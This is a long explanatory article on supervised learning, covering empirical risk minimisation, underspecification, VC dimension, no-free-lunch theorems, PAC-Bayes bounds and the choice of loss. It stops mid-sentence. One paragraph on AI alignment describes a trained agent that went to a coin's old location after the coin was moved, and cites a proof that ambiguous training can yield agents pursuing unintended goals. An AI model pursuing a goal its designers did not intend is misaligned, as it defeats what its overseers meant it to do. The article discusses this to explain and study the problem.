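# Specifying the objective in supervised learning: what empirical risk minimisation leaves open

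## Supervised learning and the choices it requires

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict an output from an input, using examples whose outputs are already recorded. *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026), the first lecture of a graduate course at New York University, describes tasks such as naming a cat's breed from a photograph, translating a Chinese sentence into English, forecasting temperature from humidity, wind and pressure, and guessing the next word of a passage. Programs for such tasks are hard to write by hand. Most people can tell a handwritten 4 from a handwritten 9, but few could write instructions for doing so in terms of pixels.

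The usual way to turn examples into a prediction rule is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which takes a set of candidate rules and returns one whose average error on the examples is as small as possible. This procedure is incomplete because somebody has to make several decisions before it can start, and quite often many candidates tie for the smallest error.

### Risk and the best possible predictor

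Each example is a pair (x, y). The input x is usually a list of numbers, its features, and y is the label, the output recorded for that input. A predictor is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction f(x). In one case from the NYU lecture, x holds a student's midterm mark, hours of study and hours of sleep, and y is the final exam score. One possible predictor returns 72 for every student. Another returns 0.8 times the midterm mark, plus 0.2 times each of the other two features, plus 4.

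A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Squared loss is (f(x) − y)². If a student scored 80, a prediction of 72 has a squared loss of 64 and a prediction of 79 has a squared loss of 1, but both have a zero-one loss of 1.

To judge a predictor as a whole, one has to know which inputs will come up and how often. The theory therefore posits a distribution P, which assigns a probability to every possible pair (x, y), and takes the examples to be independent draws from it. The risk of f is its expected loss over P:

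R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Under zero-one loss, the expected loss is the probability of an error. The standard assumption is that future cases come from the same distribution P as the examples. Bach (2020) remarks in passing in the lecture notes *Introduction to supervised learning* that this assumption is "never met in practice".

If P were known, there would be nothing left to learn. As Bach shows, one could take each input x separately, look at the labels that go with it and their probabilities, and pick the prediction z with the smallest expected loss:

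f*(x) = a z that minimises E[loss(z, y) | x]

Statisticians call f* the Bayes predictor and its risk the Bayes risk. Under zero-one loss, f* returns the most probable label. If 70% of patients with some set of symptoms have flu, f* returns "flu" for all of them and is wrong about the other 30%. No predictor working from the same symptoms can do better, because the remaining error comes from things the input does not contain, or from labellers who disagree. Under squared loss, f* returns the mean of the labels that go with x, and under absolute loss, the median, so changing the loss can change which function is best.

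The Bayes predictor is best only for a given loss and a given distribution, and its definition does not tie it to the target, the function that the designer would want. It also need not be unique, as Bach points out. Two labels may be equally probable for some input, and where P gives a set of inputs probability zero, a predictor can return anything on them without changing its risk.

### From risk to empirical risk

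Nobody has P. What the designer has is n examples, and the natural substitute for an expectation is an average:

R_n(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a predictor with the smallest empirical risk R_n, the average loss on the examples, in a model class F. This class is the set of predictors the learner may choose from, and many textbooks call it the "hypothesis class". Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, set out the rule in these terms in the early 1990s. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* calls it an "induction principle", which is apt because the rule relies on the assumption that the function with the smallest average loss on the examples will also have a risk close to the smallest available. Least squares and maximum likelihood, both much older, are special cases.

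The assumption is safe for a single predictor chosen in advance, since R_n(f) approaches R(f) as n grows, by the law of large numbers. It can fail for ERM, which picks its predictor after seeing the examples, because it did well on them. In an extreme case from the NYU lecture, x is a random number between 0 and 1, the label is always 1, and the three examples are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The predictor that returns 1 at exactly those three points and 0 everywhere else has an empirical risk of zero, so ERM may return it. Its true risk under zero-one loss is 1, because it has memorised the data and is wrong about essentially every new input. If the model class contains only constant functions, ERM returns the constant 1 and is never wrong.

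Sutherland's (2025) course notes from the University of British Columbia, *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, show the same failure developing gradually as polynomials of increasing degree are fitted to noisy points around a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on fresh ones. By degree 14, the training error is 0.00 and the error on fresh points is above 778,000. The next section covers theorems on how rich a model class can be before this happens. Those theorems concern the gap between R_n and R, but a predictor can still be the wrong function when both that gap and its risk are small.

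### Five choices from outside the rule

Vapnik's formulation of the learning problem starts with a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor that labels each one, and a learning machine that can implement a certain set of functions. ERM takes all three as given, along with the loss and some way of choosing between functions with equal empirical risk.

1. The label. In Vapnik's set-up the aim is to approximate the supervisor's response, whatever that response may be. A hospital that trains a predictor on the diagnoses its doctors wrote down gets a predictor of written diagnoses. The disease the patient really had appears in neither R nor R_n.

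2. The loss. Is a missed case of pneumonia as bad as a false alarm, or fifty times as bad? Zero-one loss treats them alike, and no quantity of patient records will show whether it should.

3. The distribution. Risk weights every kind of input by how often it occurs, so a decision about where to collect data is also a decision about which errors count. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on predictors that fit equally well, adds that performance on any other distribution is underspecified by the ERM objective as a matter of definition, because the average runs only over data from the original one.

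4. The model class. The designer fixes it before learning starts, and it carries assumptions about how labels depend on inputs. If it is too narrow it contains no good predictor, and if it is wide enough it contains the memoriser described above.

5. A way to choose among tied predictors. Sutherland's definition of ERM lets the algorithm return "any arbitrary choice" when several predictors share the minimum. Actual software always returns some particular one, so there is always a tie-break in force, whether or not anybody meant it.

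Whatever does this last job is called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from consistency with the examples. The term does not imply prejudice. On this definition, a learner without bias could not make predictions for inputs it had not seen.

Ties can arise even in linear regression. Sutherland imagines a regression in which one feature is a person's height in metres and another is the same height in inches. As long as both columns are accurate, a weight of 1 on the metres gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.0254 on the inches, and so do infinitely many mixtures of the two. If a clinic then leaves the inches column blank and its database fills in zeros, the predictor that uses metres still works, but the one that uses inches returns zero for everybody.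 Sutherland notes that people in machine learning mostly ignore this sort of problem because the predictions are identical on P, and that ignoring it causes problems once the distribution changes.

Vapnik (2020) has tried to settle some of these choices with theory. *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* lists four questions that the theory had left open, and the first two are how to choose the loss and how to select the admissible set of functions. Vapnik answers the second with what he calls predicates. A predicate is a function φ of the input, and a predictor of probabilities is admissible only if the sum of φ(x) over the training inputs, weighted by the predicted probabilities, equals the same sum weighted by the actual labels. With φ(x) = 1, for example, the predicted probabilities must add up to the number of positive cases in the data. Each further predicate shrinks the admissible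 set. Vapnik then declares the statistical part of the theory complete, with only the choice of predicates left open. Predicates seem to make the designer's task easier, because it may be easier to name a property that predictions should preserve than to describe a set of functions, but someone still has to choose that property.

### Four functions that fit the same data

The smallest useful example has two features, each either 0 or 1. The training set can contain any number of examples of (0,0) with label 0 and (1,1) with label 1, but none of (0,1) or (1,0).

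A predictor here assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predictors. The data fix two of the four values and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 predictors fit the data perfectly.

| Input | Label in training | First feature | Second feature | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | never seen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | never seen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
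| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One predictor copies the first feature and one copies the second. AND returns 1 only if both features are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. Suppose the features are a heat sensor and a smoke sensor, and the label records whether there was a fire. The four predictors are then four alarms that disagree when there is smoke without heat. A homeowner would presumably want OR, while the keeper of an archive whose sprinklers would ruin the paper might well prefer AND, even though both could have supplied the same training data.

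Suppose P gives probability ½ to each of the two inputs that occur, (0,0) and (1,1). Under zero-one loss, R(f) is ½ if f is wrong on (0,0), plus ½ if f is wrong on (1,1), so it does not depend on f(0,1) or f(1,0). Of the 16 predictors, four have risk 0, eight have risk ½ and four have risk 1. The four in the table have risk 0, so they are all Bayes predictors, and even complete knowledge of P would not distinguish them. More examples of the same kind would not help, and neither would the usual check on held-out test data, because the test data also come from P and all four predictors score 100%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk.

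This is a different problem from having too little data. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info, shows that m two-valued features give 2^m possible inputs and 2^(2^m) possible functions, and that n distinct examples fix n of a function's values and leave the rest free. Ten features give 1,024 inputs, so after 1,000 distinct examples, 2²⁴ functions still fit, or nearly 17 million. If the 24 missing inputs occur under P, collecting more examples will eventually supply them. More examples don't help with the fire alarm, because the missing inputs never occur under P.

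Real features seldom agree perfectly, but their disagreements can be too rare to settle the choice of function in practice. Suppose the two sensors differ in one case in 10,000. A training set of 5,000 examples then has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. Even with unlimited data, choosing the wrong one of the four functions raises the risk by at most 0.0001, which an engineer comparing test scores would hardly notice.

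The designer can break the tie through one of the outside choices. One option is to change the distribution by staging a case of smoke without heat and labelling it. If the label is 1, only the second feature and OR still fit the data, and labelling one staged case of heat without smoke decides between them. Narrowing the model class is less dependable. A common restriction allows only linear threshold rules, which return 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds some cutoff. All four functions are such rules, so this restriction eliminates none of them.

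A preference for simple functions looks more promising, but according to the textbook page, what counts as simple depends on how the data are represented. In the fire alarm example, copying the heat reading and copying the smoke reading look equally simple. But the engineer could record the same readings as u, the heat reading, and v, which is 1 if the two sensors differ and 0 if they agree. The first predictor is then u, while the second is "u if v is 0, otherwise the opposite of u", which no linear threshold rule can express. If u were the smoke reading instead, the second predictor would be the simple one. The examples carry the same information in each case, but the tie-break favours whichever sensor the engineer happened to record as u.

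In AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its designers intend, this means that a system can reach the lowest possible training loss and still compute a function that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. As with the two sensors, training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go to that spot", although this agent learned from rewards rather than labels, and one agent in one game cannot show how common such failures are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere.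 The proof shows only that this is possible, and which goal a given agent ends up with depends on the tie-break.

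## What is proved about minimising empirical risk

ERM can go wrong because a large enough model class will contain predictors that fit the examples by chance. The central theorems of statistical learning theory bound the harm this can do. They hold for every distribution P and require little more than independent examples and a bounded loss. But they compare the predictor that ERM returns only with others in the same class, and much of the argument over what they justify is about that restriction.

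### A finite model class

Take a single predictor f, fixed before anyone collects the data, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Its empirical risk R_n(f) is then an average of n independent numbers, each with expectation R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the probability of a large gap between the two:

Pr[ |R_n(f) − R(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most about 0.014 with 95% confidence.

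A guarantee for a single fixed predictor is not enough for ERM, which picks the predictor that did best on the training set from among many. Suppose a class holds 1,000 predictors that all guess at random, independently of each other, and the training set has ten examples. Each predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, ERM returns a predictor with an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of ½.

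The remedy is to make every gap in the class small at the same time. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For a class F with |F| predictors, this gives

Pr[ some f in F has |R_n(f) − R(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2|F| exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate, and solving for ε gives

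ε = √( ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000), or about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 empirical risks lie within 0.023 of the corresponding true risks. Learning theorists call this property uniform convergence.

When it holds, ERM cannot do much worse than the best predictor in the class. Write f̂ for the predictor that ERM returns and f_F for the one with the smallest risk in F. Then

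R(f̂) ≤ R_n(f̂) + ε ≤ R_n(f_F) + ε ≤ R(f_F) + 2ε

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one uses the fact that no predictor in F has a smaller empirical risk than f̂. Here 2ε is 0.046, so if the best predictor in the class is wrong in 10% of cases, the one ERM returns is wrong in at most 14.6%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, derive a tighter bound for the average over training sets, where the risk of f̂ exceeds that of the best predictor by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), or 0.019 with the same numbers.

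Because ε depends on |F| through its logarithm, it grows slowly as the class gets larger. Increasing the class from a thousand predictors to a million raises ε only from 0.023 to 0.030. Halving ε, however, takes four times as many examples.

The 95% describes the procedure before the data arrive, and means that 95% of possible training sets are representative in this sense. As Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, it strictly implies nothing about the particular predictor obtained, except that a reliable method produced it. The bound also covers the worst case over all distributions, so many real problems would need far fewer examples.

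### VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite. A rule that returns 1 when a blood-pressure reading exceeds some cutoff has a version for every real number, so ln|F| is infinite. One crude fix is to count only the cutoffs that a computer can store in 64 bits, which limits the class to at most 2⁶⁴ members. With 10,000 examples, this gives a usable ε of about 0.049. But the result depends on the machine's number format, and a format with more digits would weaken the guarantee for essentially the same set of rules.

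In work that appeared in English in 1971, Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure without this defect. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to those inputs, some predictor in the class produces it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest set, the dimension is infinite.

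The cutoff rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single reading either label, but no cutoff assigns 1 to the lower of two readings and 0 to the higher. The four fire alarms from the previous section form a class with VC dimension 2, because they produce all four possible assignments on the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), but four predictors can't produce the eight assignments that three inputs would require. The number of parameters can be a misleading guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg repeats the standard example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of a suitably chosen set of points.

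A finite VC dimension helps because it limits the number of ways the predictors can label the actual data, and only those labels matter. Ten thousand distinct blood-pressure readings have 2^10,000 possible labellings, but the cutoff rules can produce only 10,001 of them. In general, a class with VC dimension d produces at most n^d + 1 labellings of n inputs. The logarithm of this bound is roughly d ln n, which grows much more slowly than n, so a union bound over labellings still works, though the proof needs extra work to handle inputs outside the sample.

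The main theorem uses a precise notion of learnability. A class is learnable if some method achieves the following for every ε and δ: given enough examples, and whatever the distribution P, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor whose risk is within ε of the smallest in the class. For binary classification under zero-one loss, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory makes four conditions equivalent:

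- the class has the uniform convergence property;
- the class is learnable;
- ERM learns it;
- its VC dimension is finite.

Up to constant factors, the number of examples required is (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε². This is a lower bound as well as an upper bound, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The theorem holds no matter how ERM breaks ties.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

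A predictor can be bad for reasons that the theorem does not touch. Let R* be the Bayes risk, the smallest that any predictor could have, and let f̃ be the predictor that the training software actually returns, which may not be a true minimiser of the empirical risk. Then

R(f̃) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(f̂) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(f̂)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the predictor to the class F. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample, and the third is the optimisation error, which comes from software that doesn't minimise the empirical risk exactly. Suppose the Bayes risk is 5%, the best predictor in the class errs 12% of the time, the exact empirical risk minimiser 14% and the software's output 15%. The approximation error is then 7 percentage points, the estimation error 2 and the optimisation error 1.

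The theorem bounds the estimation error but not the approximation error, which depends on how well the class suits P. Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, but it weakens the bound on the estimation error. This trade-off is the usual reason for not making the class as large as possible. Uniform convergence also helps somewhat with optimisation. If the software's output has an empirical risk within ρ of the minimum, the argument above shows that its risk is within 2ε + ρ of the best in the class. An output with zero empirical risk has ρ = 0, because no empirical risk can be lower.

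All three terms are differences in R, which is defined only once the loss, the distribution and the label are fixed. If a hospital's labels record what doctors wrote, the theorem guarantees good predictions of what doctors write. Sterkenburg similarly argues that applying the theorem to a real problem requires someone to judge whether independent sampling and zero-one error suit that problem, and that this judgement cannot be checked mathematically.

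In the fire-alarm example, all three errors are zero for each of the four tied predictors, so the theorem's guarantee is fully met even when the designer wanted OR and got AND. A sharper version could not help, because the bound depends only on the predictor's empirical risk and on the class as a whole, so tied predictors from the same class get the same bound.

### No free lunch

The guarantee is relative to a class. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concern whether a learner can work well without such a class.

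The fire alarm example is enough to show the original version. The two inputs missing from the training data, (0,1) and (1,0), have four possible labellings. Any learner has to predict a label for each input. The table shows how many of the two predictions are correct.

| Learner returns | Labels of (0,1), (1,0) are 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
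| First feature | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one correct prediction out of two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the same demonstration with eight kinds of porridge, where the learner has data on six. In general, every learner has an expected error of ½ on inputs outside the training set when we average uniformly over all the ways labels could depend on inputs. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this reading, a learner that picks the predictor with the largest empirical risk is as well justified as ERM.

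The result holds because the average is uniform. Giving the four labellings equal weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each unseen input, so past data can't help predict those labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues that describes the uniform average as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible.

Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it, and that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting weightings this way assumes a uniform distribution over the weightings themselves. They also see no reason to accept that there is an objective probability distribution over possible learning problems, an assumption that Wolpert's framework requires and ordinary learning theory does not. This seems right, and a designer who rejects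 the uniform average does not have to produce a better one.

A weaker theorem holds without any such average. For every learner, and every training-set size n below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some predictor has zero risk and the learner's expected risk is at least ¼. The proof takes 2n equally likely inputs, which have 2^(2n) possible labellings. A training set of n examples covers at most half of these inputs, and averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the rest. Its average risk is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad case exists. With 30 two-valued features there are over a billion possible inputs, so even 500 million examples do not rule such cases out.

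This argument also proves the missing half of the theorem on VC dimension, that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable. For every n, such a class shatters some set of 2n inputs, so it contains a perfect predictor for each labelling of that set. Any learner still does badly on at least one of these labellings.

Wolpert measured error only on inputs outside the training set, whereas the ordinary risk R covers all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the difference is often negligible. With 40 two-valued features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million. The fire alarm example is an exception, because a tied predictor has zero ordinary risk but may still be wrong on both unseen inputs.

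### Failure without averages

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves stronger results that need no weighting of possible worlds. Belot's learner predicts each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it, and succeeds if its predictions are always right from some point on.

Any method succeeds at this on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If a method is always right after a certain point, the finite string of digits up to that point, together with the method's predictions, determines the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings.

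Choosing among methods is also unavoidable. Every method has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which reverses each of its predictions and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. And for any method, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and on further sequences. The better method combines the first with a second that handles the extra sequences, and switches between them after every mistake. It eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that either of them eventually gets right. So no method is best, but some are strictly better than others, which conflicts with the claim that all methods are equivalent.

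A weaker standard allows mistakes to continue for ever, provided their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Both the successes and the failures are then uncountable, but the successes are still "meagre", a topological term for sets that are negligibly small in a certain sense. Belot obtains similar results for computable methods and for learners that issue probabilities instead of guesses.

Belot's theorems are less worrying for someone using ERM than they sound, because they allow any sequence at all, while ERM's guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution. Topological rarity is also a poor guide to what a learner will meet. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads tends to ½ with probability 1, yet the set of sequences in which it does so is meagre. Belot's theorems do establish that the lack of a universal learner does not depend on Wolpert's uniform average,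 but they leave open whether anyone has reason to expect the sequences in which a method fails.

### The model class as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin their own reply to the no-free-lunch theorems by distinguishing ERM from the functions the theorems apply to, which take data and return a predictor. ERM also needs a model class, and it returns nothing until someone supplies one. The theorems do apply to ERM combined with a particular class, and each such combination fails on some problems. But a general procedure that accepts any class has no fixed bias of its own to justify, apart from assumptions built into the learning problem, such as independent sampling.

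We can reasonably demand that such a procedure do well relative to whatever class it receives, and the bound for finite classes shows that ERM does. Reversing the signs in the proof shows that the opposite rule, empirical risk maximisation, approaches the worst predictor in the class at the same rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification. It gives a clear sense in which minimising the error is better than maximising it, as long as the class is small enough relative to the sample.

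This appears to contradict Wolpert's theorem, by which ERM and its opposite both have an expected error of ½ under the uniform average. Suppose there are again 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, and so many possible inputs that the two ways of measuring error give practically the same result. ERM is then on average within 0.019 of the best predictor in the class, and its opposite is within 0.019 of the worst. If both have an expected risk of ½, the expected risk of the best predictor is at least 0.481 and that of the worst is at most 0.519. Under the uniform average, then, the best predictor in any class of this size is at most barely better than guessing, so ERM can come close to it and still have an expected error of ½.

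This reply is modelled on a response to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that all reasoning from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that only reasoning of the same kind could support this assumption. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that although every such inference requires some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all require the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this to machine learning. A designer who uses decision trees to predict loan defaults relies on a belief about loan defaults, and doesn't need a general principle that the universe is suited to learning.

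They concede that this does not defeat scepticism. The belief about loan defaults probably came from an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and the demand for justification can go on indefinitely. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems add nothing to Hume's problem.

The reply successfully defends ERM as a procedure. It is much less help in deciding whether to trust a particular predictor, because that predictor came from ERM with a particular class, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply in full to that combination.

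### An argument for simple classes

Sterkenburg (2024) argues that the theory gives a reason to prefer simpler classes, meaning those with a lower VC dimension. The argument starts with a designer who has some knowledge of the problem and wants a method that is reliable relative to that knowledge. Learnability is a reasonable way to make "reliable" precise. By the fundamental theorem, the class that expresses this knowledge is learnable only if its VC dimension is finite, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The designer should therefore use the simplest class that the knowledge allows.

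This differs from the more familiar advice to prefer simple predictors. Whether a predictor counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, as it did when the engineer recorded the sensor readings in a different form. The VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on how its predictors are described or on whether they are simple. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who remarked in 1978 that similar results would have been the same for an arbitrary set of equally many hypotheses. For example, ε is 0.023 for a thousand short formulas and also for a thousand very long ones.

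The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in the 1990s that such theorems only reassure people who picked a small class of predictors in advance and were lucky enough to find a good one in it, and that they offer no guidance on how to choose the class. Sterkenburg accepts this as an objection to any absolute justification of simplicity, but replies that inquiry always starts from some existing beliefs and that it is worth knowing how best to proceed from them.

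Without such beliefs, the argument would justify not learning from data at all, because a class with only one predictor has VC dimension 0 and no estimation error, and so has the best guarantee. Sterkenburg notes this and relies on prior knowledge to rule it out. In some problems, though, prior knowledge is so weak that any class that accurately reflected it would be too large for the bound to be useful.

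Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation uses the data to help choose the class of predictors, but the designer still has to supply a list of classes in order of increasing VC dimension. The method minimises the sum of the empirical risk and a penalty that grows with the dimension. Suppose the lowest empirical risks in three classes are 0.20, 0.11 and 0.10, and the penalties are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. The totals are 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17, so the method picks the second class.

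### Choosing between classes

How much a model-relative justification helps with this choice depends on how the candidate classes differ. If two classes both contain a good predictor and one has a lower VC dimension, Sterkenburg's argument supports choosing that simpler class. If nobody knows which class contains a good predictor, the designer can often use data to choose. The simplest form of cross-validation runs m learning algorithms on half of the examples and keeps the predictor that does best on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this predictor's expected risk exceeds that of the best of the m algorithms, each trained on the same half, by at most √(ln m / n), where n is the total number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.026 for a thousand algorithms and 0.037 for a million, so a designer who is unsure about the class can try a great many.

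Four classes that each contain a single fire alarm all have VC dimension 0, so the preference for simplicity doesn't separate them. Cross-validation doesn't either, because all four tie. A designer who knows that an alarm should sound when there is smoke without heat can rule out AND and the heat sensor, but that knowledge comes from thinking about fires. The theory can compare classes by how reliably a learner finds a low-risk predictor in them, but it gives no basis for choosing between candidates that agree on everything P produces.

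### Networks that fit random labels

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply works best when the designer's assumptions are expressed in the model class. They acknowledge that the class and the learning procedure are hard to separate in deep learning, which trains neural networks with very many adjustable weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported the experiment that made this difficulty famous.

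The experimenters replaced the labels in standard image-recognition datasets with random ones, so that the pictures no longer carried any information about the labels. They then trained ordinary networks, without changing the settings, by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss. On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once they had started. Networks also fitted images whose pixels the experimenters had scrambled or replaced with noise, and started sooner than with random labels.

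In another series of runs, the experimenters varied the share of labels they randomised. As that share approached 100%, the error on test images rose towards 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

This is consistent with the theorems, but it shows that they are uninformative for such networks. After training on random labels, a network has a training error of zero and a test error of about 0.9. Any ε that bounds the gap between the two errors for every predictor in the class and every distribution must therefore be at least about 0.9. Uniform convergence can give no smaller ε when the labels are genuine, although the same networks then do well on new pictures. The crude count above is uninformative too. A million weights at 64 bits each give up to 2^64,000,000 predictors, so bringing ε down to 0.05 would require nearly nine billion examples.

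*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label experiment counts against the idea that the training method uses only a small, simple part of the class, to which the theory could then be applied. The networks fitted random labels with almost no training error, which they could not have done if that part were simple. Regularisation, which adds penalties or restrictions to discourage complicated fits, does not explain performance on new data either. The 2016 experiments found that it may improve that performance but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

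A different reply gives up the idea that every predictor must have the same ε. Before seeing the data, the designer gives each predictor f a weight w(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, each predictor then gets a share of the failure probability δ in proportion to its weight, and the gap for f becomes

ε(f) = √( ( ln(1/w(f)) + ln(2/δ) ) / 2n )

Equal weights of 1/|F| give the earlier formula. One can instead fix a code for describing predictors and give weight 2^(−L) to a predictor whose description takes L bits. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another.) Predictors with short descriptions then have tight bounds, even if the class also contains every memoriser.

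CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. If a network's behaviour can be described in 1,000 bits, its gap is at most 0.084 with 95% confidence. At 10,000 bits the limit is 0.26. Random labels cannot be compressed, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them from ten categories almost always needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore be informative for a network trained on genuine labels and uninformative for one trained on random labels, even though both came from the same class by the same method. The bound avoids the objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* because it does not require the effective class to be simple for every dataset.

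PAC-Bayes bounds develop the same idea. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee that ε and δ express.) The learner returns a probability distribution over predictors, and the penalty depends on how far this distribution has moved from the initial weights on the predictors. This suits neural networks, because many nearby settings of a network's parameters often predict almost equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017) for the observation that one can shorten the description of such networks by rounding their parameters coarsely, without losing accuracy. The initial weights on the predictors look like a Bayesian prior, but the bound holds whether or not anybody believes them. A strict Bayesian objects that rational learning has to start from probabilities one does believe.

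These bounds explain why a compressible network with low training error should do well on new data from P, but not why training on real photographs tends to produce compressible networks, which depends on the preferences built into training. The code is also a choice from outside, and it has to be fixed before the data arrive. A code that gives OR a shorter description than AND yields a tighter bound for OR, while another code does the reverse. Both bounds are valid because both alarms have zero risk under P, and the difference between the bounds reflects only the choice of code.

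## What the choice of loss determines

With more data, ERM gets closer to the smallest risk in its model class. Which predictor has that risk depends on the loss, however much data there is.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, and that five patients with identical records stayed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 days. Suppose also that exactly these proportions hold for all patients with this record, so more data would add nothing. A predictor has to return one number for all of them, and the table gives the average loss of four candidate predictions.

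| Prediction (days) | Zero-one loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Quantile loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 29.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 24.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 101.8 | 0.9 |

No number would give a lower loss than the smallest entry in each column. The best prediction is therefore 1 day under zero-one loss, 2 days under absolute loss, 4 under squared loss and 13 under the quantile loss.

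Zero-one loss picks the most common value, as in the earlier flu example. For squared loss, write μ for the mean stay and split the error Y − z into (Y − μ) + (μ − z). When this is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because Y − μ averages zero, which leaves

E[(Y − z)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − z)²

The variance, here 20.8, does not depend on z, so the best prediction is z = μ = 4.

Under absolute loss, raising z by a small amount h adds h to the loss for every patient who stayed z days or less and subtracts h for everyone who stayed longer. At z = 2, three of the five patients stayed two days or less, so raising z increases the total loss. Three of the five also stayed two days or more, so lowering z increases it too. The total loss is therefore lowest at the median. If the longest stay had been 100 days, the median would still be 2, but the mean would be 21.4.

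The quantile loss at 90% is 0.9 for each day the prediction is too short and 0.1 for each day it is too long. Raising the prediction z lowers the average loss as long as more than 10% of patients stay longer than z. One patient in five stays longer than three days, so the prediction rises to 13 days. This number would suit a manager for whom a missing bed costs nine times as much as an empty one, but it is a poor answer to a family asking when to expect someone home.

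### Consistent losses and elicitable quantities

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) defines a loss as consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if predicting that quantity minimises the expected loss whatever the distribution of the labels. The loss is strictly consistent if no other prediction does as well. A quantity is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. Means, medians and other quantiles are all elicitable.

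Many losses can elicit the same quantity. Under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

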